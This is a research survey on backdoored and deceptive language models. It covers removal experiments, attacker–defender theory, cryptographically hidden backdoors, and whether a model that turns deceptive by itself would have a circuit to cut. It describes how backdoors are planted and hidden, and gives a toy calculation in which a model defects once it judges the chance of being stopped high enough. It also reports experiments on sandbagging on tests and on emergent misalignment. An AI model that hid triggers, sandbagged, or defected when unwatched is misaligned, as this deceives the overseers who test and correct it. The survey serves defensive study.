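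Training a model to remove one backdoor often disabled others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor, which the team had added much later, weakened both. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect, so forgetting alone doesn't explain these results. Compared with the clean training, the removals changed scores on three general tests by about two points at most.

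The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any of the other six backdoors left them almost intact, and even removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style. But Iwahana and colleagues reduced the ASR of a backdoor that inserted "You are stupid" from 100% to 1.5%, using a dummy with the same sentence.

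#### Measuring the distance between two removals

To explain which backdoors disappear together, the researchers compared how different removals change the model. They gave it prompts with the French trigger, for example, and measured how far the output of every attention head and MLP had moved since before the removal. This gives a list of numbers, one for each component. They made one list for the removal of the French backdoor itself and one for the removal of another backdoor, and added up the differences:

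*distance = Σ |shift from removing the other backdoor − shift from removing French|*

Suppose a model has three components and removing French moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing German moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, its distance from the French removal is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing "MY NAME IS BOB" moves them by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, its distance is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The German removal is closer to the French one, so it should suppress the French trigger better.

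That is roughly what happened. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was 0.875 to 0.945, where 1 would mean that a greater distance always went with a higher ASR. These figures appear to combine all the backdoors in a model. For single backdoors that these models had learned well, the correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.98. The overall figures for the two Gaperon models were lower, at 0.695 and 0.721. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

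Part of this correlation is unsurprising because the researchers measured both quantities throughout training, and at the start of every removal the model has hardly changed, so the distance and the ASR are both high. The measure also records only how far each component moved, not in which direction, so two removals could push the same head in opposite directions and still count as identical. Calculating the distance requires prompts with the French trigger, so it can help explain why a known backdoor disappeared, but defenders can't use it to check whether an unknown one has.

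A bigger limitation is that nearly all the triggers had the same form. A model trained to ignore three rare words in the middle of a text may learn to ignore any three rare words, which would help perhaps only against attackers who use that kind of trigger. The researchers tested this once by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They point out that these two backdoors had little influence on each other to begin with, which limits what the test can show.

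Iwahana and colleagues got the removal of a single-word trigger to carry over to a writing-style trigger, but only with the same payload. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports removals that carried over between payloads, but almost always with the same form of trigger. A developer who knows neither the trigger nor the payload needs a removal that carries over to a different trigger form and a different payload at once, and would have no triggered prompts to check whether the retraining had worked.

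## What theory says about circuits that cannot be seen or removed

When a search misses a backdoor, a better algorithm might find it. Theorists ask whether any algorithm could succeed. Their answers depend on whether the defender has to find a trigger, recognise one when it arrives, or only stop it from working.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study functions that take a string of *n* bits and answer 0 or 1. They fix a class *F* of such functions, for example all decision trees up to a certain size, and let two players compete:

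1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution *D* over inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x\** from *D*.
3. The attacker sees *x\** and chooses a backdoored function *f\** from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on *x\**, but the two may disagree with probability at most *ε* on an input drawn from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *f\** with the trigger *x\**.
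5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender gets a complete description of the function, much as an engineer has a model's weights, and can draw further inputs from *D* together with the function's answers. The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker.

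Recognising a trigger when it appears in an input is easier than an auditor's job, because the defender never has to search for the trigger. It is still useful, because the system can then refuse to answer. The payload would not appear, although the circuit would stay in the model.

Without the rule that chance picks the trigger, the defender would often have no hope of winning the game. Suppose that every function in the class answers 1 on one password and 0 on everything else. An attacker who saw *x\** before choosing *f* could make *x\** the password of *f* and give *f\** a different random password. The attacker would then be removing a special case from *f* instead of adding one. The defender would always see a function with a random password and an input that almost certainly isn't that password, and could only guess. The rule prevents this by making the attacker fix *f* before *x\**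 is drawn.

### What a defender with unlimited time can do

The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because no such function can output 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

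Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence with which a class is *ε*-defendable is

*max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))*

as VC(*F*) grows, where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The confidence therefore approaches 1 exactly when *ε* shrinks faster than 1/VC(*F*). The full proof gives the constants. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the two functions may disagree on one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time, and no strategy can guarantee more than 99.95%.

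The defender can win by learning the function again. It draws a small sample of inputs with the suspect function's answers, uses them to predict the answer on the given input, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects. A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an input on which *f* and *f\** disagree. With about 1/(5*ε*) inputs per sample, at most a fifth of the samples include such an input, which is few enough for a majority vote to work.

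The exact version takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to *polynomial time*, the usual standard for feasible computation. They call a class *efficiently defendable* if, for some polynomial *p*, a strategy that runs in time polynomial in *n* and 1/*δ* wins with confidence 1 − *δ* whenever *ε* < 1/*p*(*n*, 1/*δ*).

A class of functions is efficiently *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a close approximation to any function in the class. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions.

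The reverse is false, at least when all programs can consult a shared source of random answers (the "random oracle model"). In one counterexample, each function looks random, except that its description may openly list one input with a special answer. Nobody can efficiently learn such a function from examples, but a defender can read the description and check whether the given input is the listed one.

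### When the trigger is a branch

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each result leads either to another check or to a leaf, which gives the output. A tree's size is its number of leaves.

Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely and that the trees have at most *s* leaves, where *s* is polynomial in *n*. They prove that this class is efficiently defendable by a strategy that draws no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. The defender runs the suspect tree on the given input, counts the different bits *k* that it asks about on the way to the leaf, and rejects if

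*2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s*

The left side is the probability that a random input reaches the same leaf, so the defender rejects inputs that reach a rarely used leaf. The proof requires *ε* < *δ*²/*s*².

Suppose that inputs have 16 bits, trees have at most 20 leaves and *δ* is 0.1. The original tree simply outputs the first bit. The trigger turns out to be sixteen 1s, and the attacker builds this tree:

```
if bit 1 is 0: output 0
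else if bit 2 is 0: output 1
else if bit 3 is 0: output 1
...
else if bit 16 is 0: output 1
else: output 0
```

It has 17 leaves and differs from the original only on the trigger, which is one input in 65,536. That is below the limit of *δ*²/*s*², or one in 40,000. The cutoff *δ*/*s* is 0.005, which is between 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) and 2⁻⁷ (about 0.008), so the defender rejects any input that reaches an eighth question. That includes the trigger, which goes through all sixteen.

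False alarms are limited because a tree has at most 20 leaves. If each rare leaf receives at most 0.5% of random inputs, together they receive at most 10%. The original tree in this example has no rare leaves.

Sending the trigger to a common leaf instead would usually create too many disagreements. Because the trigger is random, it also reaches a common leaf in the original tree at least 90% of the time. A path to a common leaf tests at most seven bits, so the two paths together test at most fourteen. At least one input in 16,384 matches the trigger on all of those bits and therefore reaches the same two leaves. The trees disagree on every such input, which is at least four times as many disagreements as the attacker may create.

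In this tree, an engineer could also delete the branch without knowing the trigger. If the tree stops after seven questions and outputs 1 for any input that gets that far, only the answer to the trigger changes. Fine-pruning uses the same idea when it deletes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. In another tree, this cut might also lose some correct answers, but with these settings the rare leaves could affect at most 10% of random inputs.

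### Why the trick fails for circuits

A Boolean circuit combines bits with gates such as "and" and "or", and the result of one gate can feed into others. A defender might hope to spot a trigger by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read, whom Christiano and colleagues credit with the example, found a backdoor that defeats this. With four bits it looks like this:

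```
f  = x3 and x4
f* = (((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2) or (x4 and x3)) and x3
```

The two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. The same construction works for any number of bits. With 40 bits, the trigger is one input in about a trillion. Yet on random inputs every gate still receives each combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so no single gate is in an unusual state when the trigger arrives.

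Multiplying out the brackets turns *f\** into "(*x*₁ and *x*₂ and *x*₃) or (*x*₃ and *x*₄)", and the first part is the hidden branch. Whether a trigger passes through a rare state can therefore depend on how the function is written. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite formulas before inspecting them, but they leave open whether shallow circuits like these are efficiently defendable.

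Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. Under these assumptions, rewriting cannot be enough for general circuits. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.

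The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know its secret key. The original function *f* is an obfuscated copy of it. For the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key at *x\**, which means altering it so that it still gives the right answer everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer at *x\**. The attacker then obfuscates this program:

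```
if x == x*: output the opposite of the original answer
else: output the original answer, using the punctured key
```

Before obfuscation, anyone could find and delete the branch. A third program, which has the same branch but gives the correct answer at *x\**, helps explain why nobody can afterwards. This third program behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored program only in one stored bit, and without the full key that bit looks random whether it is right or wrong. A polynomial-time defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing. With unlimited time, the same defender would almost always win, because *ε* is only 2⁻ⁿ.

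The theorem is about recognising a trigger, but it also limits removal. If a defender could efficiently repair any circuit so that it gave the original answer on the trigger, they could run the repaired and unrepaired versions on the given input and reject it if the outputs differed. That would win the game, so no efficient general repair exists under the same assumptions.

The proof relies on the right answer looking as random as a coin toss. But a developer can often tell that an insult or a piece of sabotaged code is wrong without knowing what the original model would have written. The theorem does not rule out defences that use this ability.

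Finding a trigger can be hard even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the problem of deciding whether an image classifier made of ReLU neurons has a trigger patch, a set of fixed pixel values that forces a chosen label whatever the rest of the image shows. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even someone who guesses the right patch has to confirm that it works with every possible setting of the other pixels. This result applies to the hardest networks, and the problem could be much easier for typical trained networks.

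### Undetectable backdoors

Christiano and colleagues let their defender see the input because an earlier result had shown how badly a defender can do without seeing it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, without the bank noticing. The paper contains two separate claims about such backdoors, with very different consequences for anyone hoping to cut the backdoor out.

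The *black-box* claim covers a bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company adds a digital signature check to the classifier. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key verifies them. The classifier treats part of each application as a message and the unimportant digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key, so nobody without it can feasibly find an application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one. This works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

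Reading the weights does not help the bank find such an application either, but it may well reveal the check. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspection. The same paper discusses cryptographic backdoors that Draguns and colleagues built directly into transformer weights in 2024. Finding the triggers for these backdoors is infeasible even for someone who has the weights.

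The *white-box* claim is stronger because it applies even when the bank has every weight and all the training data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank still cannot efficiently tell whether the classifier has a backdoor. However, Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for particular training methods, which produce networks with a single hidden layer.

One of these methods, called random Fourier features, passes the input through many cosine waves with random weights and then trains only the final layer. The company follows the method exactly, except that it draws the "random" weights from a rigged distribution, which no efficient test can distinguish from the correct one. The rigged weights share a hidden pattern, so adding a secret vector to any input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. This flips the sign of every feature and reverses the decision.

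A weakness of these constructions is that anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can recover the secret vector by subtraction. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that in the cosine construction, an outsider can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as the company's own.

Their own construction avoids this problem and works for deep networks. The backdoored and honest networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help tell them apart. But the first layer has to be a random matrix that training never changes, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The secret also lets its owner find very different inputs with almost the same output, which is far from making a language model write sabotaged code after a trigger.

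### Finding a trigger and deleting its check

An engineer who finds the signature check in the loan classifier can disable every trigger by deleting the check or fixing its result at "invalid". The engineer doesn't need a valid signature to do this, because cryptography protects the secret key but not the part of the network that verifies signatures.

Deleting the check is also more reliable than retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but that gradient descent cannot change. The new network is similar in size, with one extra layer, and has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Every gradient is therefore zero, whatever the training data. An engineer can still alter the network's behaviour by changing many weights at once.

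The cosine network has no separate check to delete, because every feature takes part in both the ordinary decision and the backdoor. Redrawing the random weights and retraining the final layer would remove the backdoor, but that amounts to training a new classifier. The obfuscated circuit had a separate branch in the attacker's source code, but no efficient method can find it in the finished version and restore the original answer.

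A proof that nobody can find a trigger does not by itself rule out cutting the circuit. The circuit is harder to cut if the check for the trigger is also hidden, or if it cannot be separated from computation the network uses for other, useful tasks.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method adapts *self-correction*, an idea from the 1980s.

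Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Someone who wants 27 + 58 can get it without asking for it directly. They pick a random number, say 64, and ask for 27 + 64, which is 91, and 58 − 64, which is 94 modulo 100. Then they ask for 91 + 94 and get 85, the right answer. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

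An attacker could defeat this simple version by corrupting every sum that involves 27. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose the inputs they give the suspect model so that each one, taken on its own, looks like a random draw from all inputs. A model that is accurate on average will give correct outputs for most of them, no matter which inputs the attacker chose to corrupt.

For a function that is close to linear, the method is to choose two random points on a straight line through the input of interest, query the model at both, and extend the line through its answers to that input. If the model answers 32 at position 10 and 62 at position 20, the slope is 3, so the answer at position 5 should be 17, even if a backdoor makes the model answer 1,000 there. Taking the median over many pairs of points removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The number of queries does not grow with the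 number of input dimensions *n*, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to *n*. However, small errors in the model's answers grow by a factor of about *n*.

The results cover three classes of functions:

- **Nearly linear functions**, with the method just described. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, a refined version reduces the growth in errors.
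- **Functions close to a polynomial**, with more points on each line. Errors grow very quickly with the degree of the polynomial.
- **Functions close to a "Fourier-heavy" one.** These are sums of parities, each of which records whether the number of 1s in some group of input bits is odd or even, and every parity in the sum must have a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits belong here.

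For linear and polynomial functions, the method computes a safe answer to one input at a time and leaves the suspect model unchanged, so the backdoor is still in the weights. For Fourier-heavy functions, it builds a complete new model. A backdoor on rare inputs barely changes the weight of any parity, so the method can query the suspect model to identify which parities matter, then use fresh examples from a trusted source to find their weights.

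None of this requires access to the model's weights. It does require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which a defender can test, and the true answers to have the assumed structure, which is harder to confirm. The inputs must also be spread evenly over the space of possibilities. Prompts to a language model are far from evenly spread, and nobody knows of a comparable structure in good answers to them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their approach needs some structure, because if the true answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting fresh examples.

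The self-correction result is compatible with the one about obfuscated circuits because the two concern different kinds of function. Self-correction works when a function's outputs on other inputs determine its correct output on the trigger. In the obfuscated-circuit proof, the attacker chooses an original function that looks completely random, so its outputs on other inputs can't be used to predict its output on the trigger.

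The 2022 paper already contained a simpler defence of this kind, which averages a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It works if correct answers change smoothly with the input and the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change.

### Would ordinary training hide a circuit this well?

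The attackers in these proofs write a function directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Someone who slips documents into a training set has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Each label marks whether the input should activate the payload.

Kaneko proves that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is infeasible for others to reconstruct. If training on the labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

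Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the proof. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same number of examples reached 85 to 93%. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add them up modulo 1,024 and compare the result with 512. Both the backdoored models and the defenders stayed at chance level, about 50%. The models scored 82 to 87% on their training examples because they had memorised many of them, but they had not learned the rule.

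A developer who has never seen the trigger has none of the examples the defender needs. Kaneko tested one way to get them, using triggers made of one to ten phrases that all had to be present. Kaneko used an existing search method, which requires knowing the payload, to propose likely triggers, and took the labels from the backdoored model's responses. When the trigger had one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

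A defender may learn the trigger rule well enough to predict exactly which inputs activate the payload and still not know which weights to change. Kaneko's proof rules out a cryptographic barrier to reconstructing the rule, but a trained network could still compute a simple rule in a way that no engineer can work out.

Training seems unlikely to produce cryptography by accident. Bogdanov and colleagues note that nearly all cryptographic systems rely on rigid arithmetic, which small changes destroy and which networks trained on noisy data cannot easily express. But they also note that the random matrix in their construction, a common tool in machine learning, has the hard-to-find pairs of inputs even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Cryptographic hardness can therefore exist in a network without anyone designing it, although this example concerns pairs of inputs and not a hidden trigger.

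ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated program in the proof. It finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, because researchers still don't understand most of what happens inside trained networks. Gaperon's French trigger, whose signal is spread over many attention heads, fits this description fairly well, but researchers who knew the trigger could still almost stop it.

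A developer also has a record of how the model was made, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof about circuits, a defender with the original secret key could compute the correct answer for any input and see whether the program had changed it. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function was made. Nobody has yet shown that a neural network's training history could serve the same purpose as the key.

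## Whether a model that turned bad by itself would have such a circuit

Nearly all the trigger circuits that researchers have traced and cut came from planted backdoors. Developers also worry about a model that nobody tampered with, which behaves well in training and testing only because it expects a better moment to act on its own goals. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Whether such a model would contain a circuit to cut depends on how it would decide to defect.

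### The case for extra machinery

In 2023 Stephen Casper, who had been comparing tools for finding planted backdoors, argued that an engineer should treat planted backdoors and deception that a model develops by itself as nearly the same problem. Someone debugging a finished model doesn't need to know why it deceives. Like a backdoored model, a model that became deceptive by itself would have a trigger that is hard to find during development, and probably a substantial amount of circuitry for the harmful behaviour.

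If the circuitry exists, a developer may be able to activate it without the trigger. Nobody can put the factors of RSA-2048 in a test prompt, but it may be much easier to alter the model's activations so that it behaves as if it had read them. The developer can then train the model to behave well under these alterations, a method known as latent adversarial training. Casper preferred this method to tracing circuits by hand, which he thought was neither necessary nor sufficient for fixing hidden misalignment.

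Casper also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Researchers usually plant backdoors by adding a conspicuous pattern to some of the training data, and deception would not arise that way. In one experiment with image classifiers, other researchers changed only the labels of photographs that happened to contain a certain object, without adding a pattern. Several detection methods failed to find the resulting backdoors. Casper's own work found that some tools could detect such backdoors, but not reliably.

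### Defection without a branch

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, replied that most backdoor research assumes a model that misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears. He suggested that a deceptive model might instead change gradually. If its behaviour depends on the impression it makes on people, it may help or harm them according to which works better at the time, with no sudden change inside the network. Casper agreed and added the point to the original argument.

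Steiner also doubted that methods for detecting backdoors would carry over. Many of them look for activity that differs statistically from the network's normal work, but deception would be a product of the model's normal reasoning. A model that plans could decide to defect with a calculation like this:

```
value of cooperating = 0
value of defecting = 10·p − 90·(1 − p)
action = the option with the higher value
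```

Here *p* is the model's estimate of the chance that nobody will stop it. If it defects, it gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 90 if its developers catch and retrain it. Defecting has the higher value whenever *p* is above 0.9, but the model stores neither the number 0.9 nor a trigger. A news report, a gap in a monitoring log, or a hundred small clues could push *p* over the threshold.

An engineer would struggle to find something to delete here. The model needs estimates like *p* for every plan it makes, and it needs the comparison to choose between any two actions. The remaining candidate is the goal that makes success worth 10, but this goal is also why the model cooperates while *p* is low, so removing it could change the good behaviour too. Nobody knows whether a large network would store a goal in a form that an engineer could remove.

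A weaker form of Casper's claim still holds, because this model does have circuitry that it would use to defect. But it also uses all of that circuitry for other things, and no part corresponds to the neuron *h* in the second toy network, which served only the payload. A planner could still develop a more separable circuit, something like a branch. During training, it would conclude "not yet" millions of times, and gradient descent might replace the full calculation with a check that needs less computation, though this is speculation.

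Steiner also thought it risky to repair a deceptive model by ablating whatever makes it switch, because the model probably has other faults that the cut would leave in place. He would rather find out why training produced deception and start again. In the calculation above, fixing *p* at zero prevents defection, but the model keeps the same goal and may pursue it in ways that do not depend on *p*.

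### Where the analogy with an attacker breaks

ARC designed its game between attacker and defender partly as a model of deceptive alignment. The original function stands for a model that is reliably well behaved, the backdoored function for a deceptive one, and the trigger for a sign that it is time to defect. When a model becomes deceptive by itself, nobody tampers with it, so the training process takes the role of the attacker. ARC acknowledges that choosing the attacker's constraints is then difficult, because an attacker without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be an unrealistic description of training.

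The requirement that the two functions rarely disagree carries over fairly well to a model that turned bad by itself. If a deceptive model misbehaved often during training, training would correct it. ARC argues that if training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, any surviving misbehaviour should be rare enough for a defender with unlimited time to win the game.

The defender wins by relearning the function from small samples, which probably miss a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model would choose when to defect by reasoning about its situation, so its trigger would not be random. Training a new model from scratch could also recreate the problem, because it repeats the kind of training that produced the deceptive one. Another strategy for the defender is to look for a more "normal" function close to the suspect one. ARC worries that this could favour deception, since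 planning towards a goal is a deep and general strategy that may count as normal.

ARC suggests several other versions of the game. In one, the attacker may choose any trigger that meets a condition which takes a lot of computation to check, so the trigger would not have to be random. Nobody has yet shown that this version would give the defender a practical way to win.

### What planted deception can show

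In a debate about *Sleeper Agents*, one critic similarly argued that the experiments support no strong conclusions about deceptive reasoning in general. Hubinger disagreed, because the models with scratchpads kept reasoning deceptively throughout their safety training. Adversarial training even increased this reasoning.

The critic answered that a network may store deceptive reasoning very differently depending on whether it learned the reasoning by imitation or worked it out as a means to some goal. The critic then imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it kind, trained it to be mean everywhere else, and found that it still reasoned kindly when the trigger appeared. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that training cannot remove kindness. Hubinger replied that the models used deceptive reasoning to produce good answers during training,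 and that training on those answers left the reasoning in place, so the scratchpad result did not depend on what happens outside training.

Hubinger's reply is a good answer to the claim that the experiments show nothing about deceptive reasoning. It is less useful to someone who wants to cut a circuit, because the critic's point about storage still stands. A circuit traced in a model that learned deception from examples may be quite different from one in a model that came to deceive through planning. Hubinger made much the same point to Filan.

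### Models that hide what they can do

A model can also defect by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and a model that sandbags on those tests may look safe enough to release. In this case the trigger is the test, and a capable model might recognise it without anyone teaching it to.

*How Language Models Learn to Deceive* describes a sandbagging circuit in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B, that had been fine-tuned to fail multiple-choice tests. Attention heads detect that the prompt is a test. MLP layers then read the correct answer from the residual stream and lower its score, using neurons that specialise by answer letter. Ablating three MLP layers raised test accuracy by 79 percentage points and preserved performance outside tests. In both models, the circuit was about 69% of the way through the layers.

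This is close to the four-line program with its deletable branch, but the payload is very simple. A neuron that lowers the score of the letter B can't make a model write subtly worse code, so more realistic sandbagging would need a different mechanism.

#### Why zero can be the wrong value

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to answer science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. This reverses the usual backdoor, because the rare input switches the good behaviour on. Deleting the circuit that detects the password would leave the model giving wrong answers permanently.

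The researchers found a direction by subtracting the average activations without the password from those with it. They then tried to restore the correct answers without using the password. Setting the component along this direction to zero recovered between 6% and 101% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model. Setting it to the value it usually has when the password is present recovered between 94% and 101% in every model.

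In the smallest model, the component was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. As the researchers raised it from the first value towards the second, accuracy stayed low until the component reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. Removing the direction set the component to zero, which was below that threshold, so the model stayed mostly locked.

The direction depended little on the subject of the questions. A direction calculated from school science questions also recovered knowledge of hazardous biology that a model was withholding. However, the direction varied with how the model had come to sandbag. Models that followed an instruction to do badly had a direction almost perpendicular to that of the password-trained models, and using it on the password-trained models recovered almost nothing.

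Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to fail whenever the prompt described an evaluation. They varied the wording and rewarded any wrong answer. These models had a third direction, and setting the component along it to its honest value recovered 95 to 101% of the lost accuracy. In three of four runs of a variant where the models generated text freely, no edit worked while keeping the text fluent.

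Since directions differ even between these artificial kinds of sandbagging, a developer can't assume that any of them would match the one in a model that began to sandbag by itself. Le and colleagues did not test that case. Their method also needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, and a model that always sandbags may not provide any.

#### A gap between intention and answer

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) proposes that early layers write the intention to sandbag along one direction, and a later layer reads it and uses it to produce an answer. Editing the direction too early would fail because later layers write the intention again, and editing it too late would fail because the wrong answer is already elsewhere in the residual stream. Editing one layer between these points recovered the ability in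 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

The edit failed at every layer in a more resistant kind of model, which Tan and colleagues had trained further so that, without the password, a whole band of layers rewrote the residual stream. The intention and its effect on the answer then appeared in the same step, so there was no point between them at which to intervene. Tan and colleagues could still restore the ability by feeding every layer the stored attention data from a run with the password, but this requires the password. Nobody knows which of these designs natural sandbagging would resemble.

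A model told to sandbag is closer in one way to a model that turned bad by itself, since nobody has changed its weights to build a circuit. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters a prompt that encouraged wrong answers. They grouped attention heads whose outputs varied together, and found that these groups became less tightly connected when the models sandbagged. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads did on average. This held for all four models and all four ways of grouping the heads.

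When the models were trying to answer correctly, the cut lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Such a small loss is encouraging, because the heads presumably have ordinary uses. But Niyigaba and colleagues switched the heads off only at the last token of the prompt and measured the loss on multiple-choice questions. A permanent cut at every token could do more damage.

### Misbehaviour that nobody trained directly

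Other experiments come closer to the natural case because the harmful behaviour goes far beyond what the researchers trained the model to do. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

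A trigger can hide emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, the original 2025 paper, reports that models trained to write insecure code only after a trigger were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. The researchers had planted the trigger and one narrow payload, the insecure code, but the broader misalignment came from how the models generalised. Betley and colleagues add that Chua and colleagues (2025) also found emergent misalignment in reasoning models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice.

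Even the trigger can arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers, as a developer might do without noticing. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In some models, coding cues still triggered misaligned answers after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

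Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. An engineer could not reasonably repair these models by deleting their ability to recognise Python or fish, so the remaining candidates for removal are the payload and its link to the trigger.

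#### A general persona

The payload seems to use features that serve many kinds of misbehaviour. Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They report ten features that induced misalignment in the original model when amplified and reduced it in the misaligned models when suppressed. The most effective one represented a "toxic persona".

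Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, looked for such a feature behind a trigger. They trained models on 500 malicious answers with the trigger and 500 harmless answers without it. The trigger increased activity along a direction that represents an "evil" persona, as did successful jailbreaks. The malicious answers came from a model that the researchers had told to be evil, which weakens this evidence. Su and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, so it is unclear whether removing the direction would disable the trigger.

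There may also be several such features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), 20% of the candidate features induced broad misalignment when amplified. In one model, the three strongest features each produced a different form of misalignment, so suppressing a single "evil" feature could leave others that still cause it.

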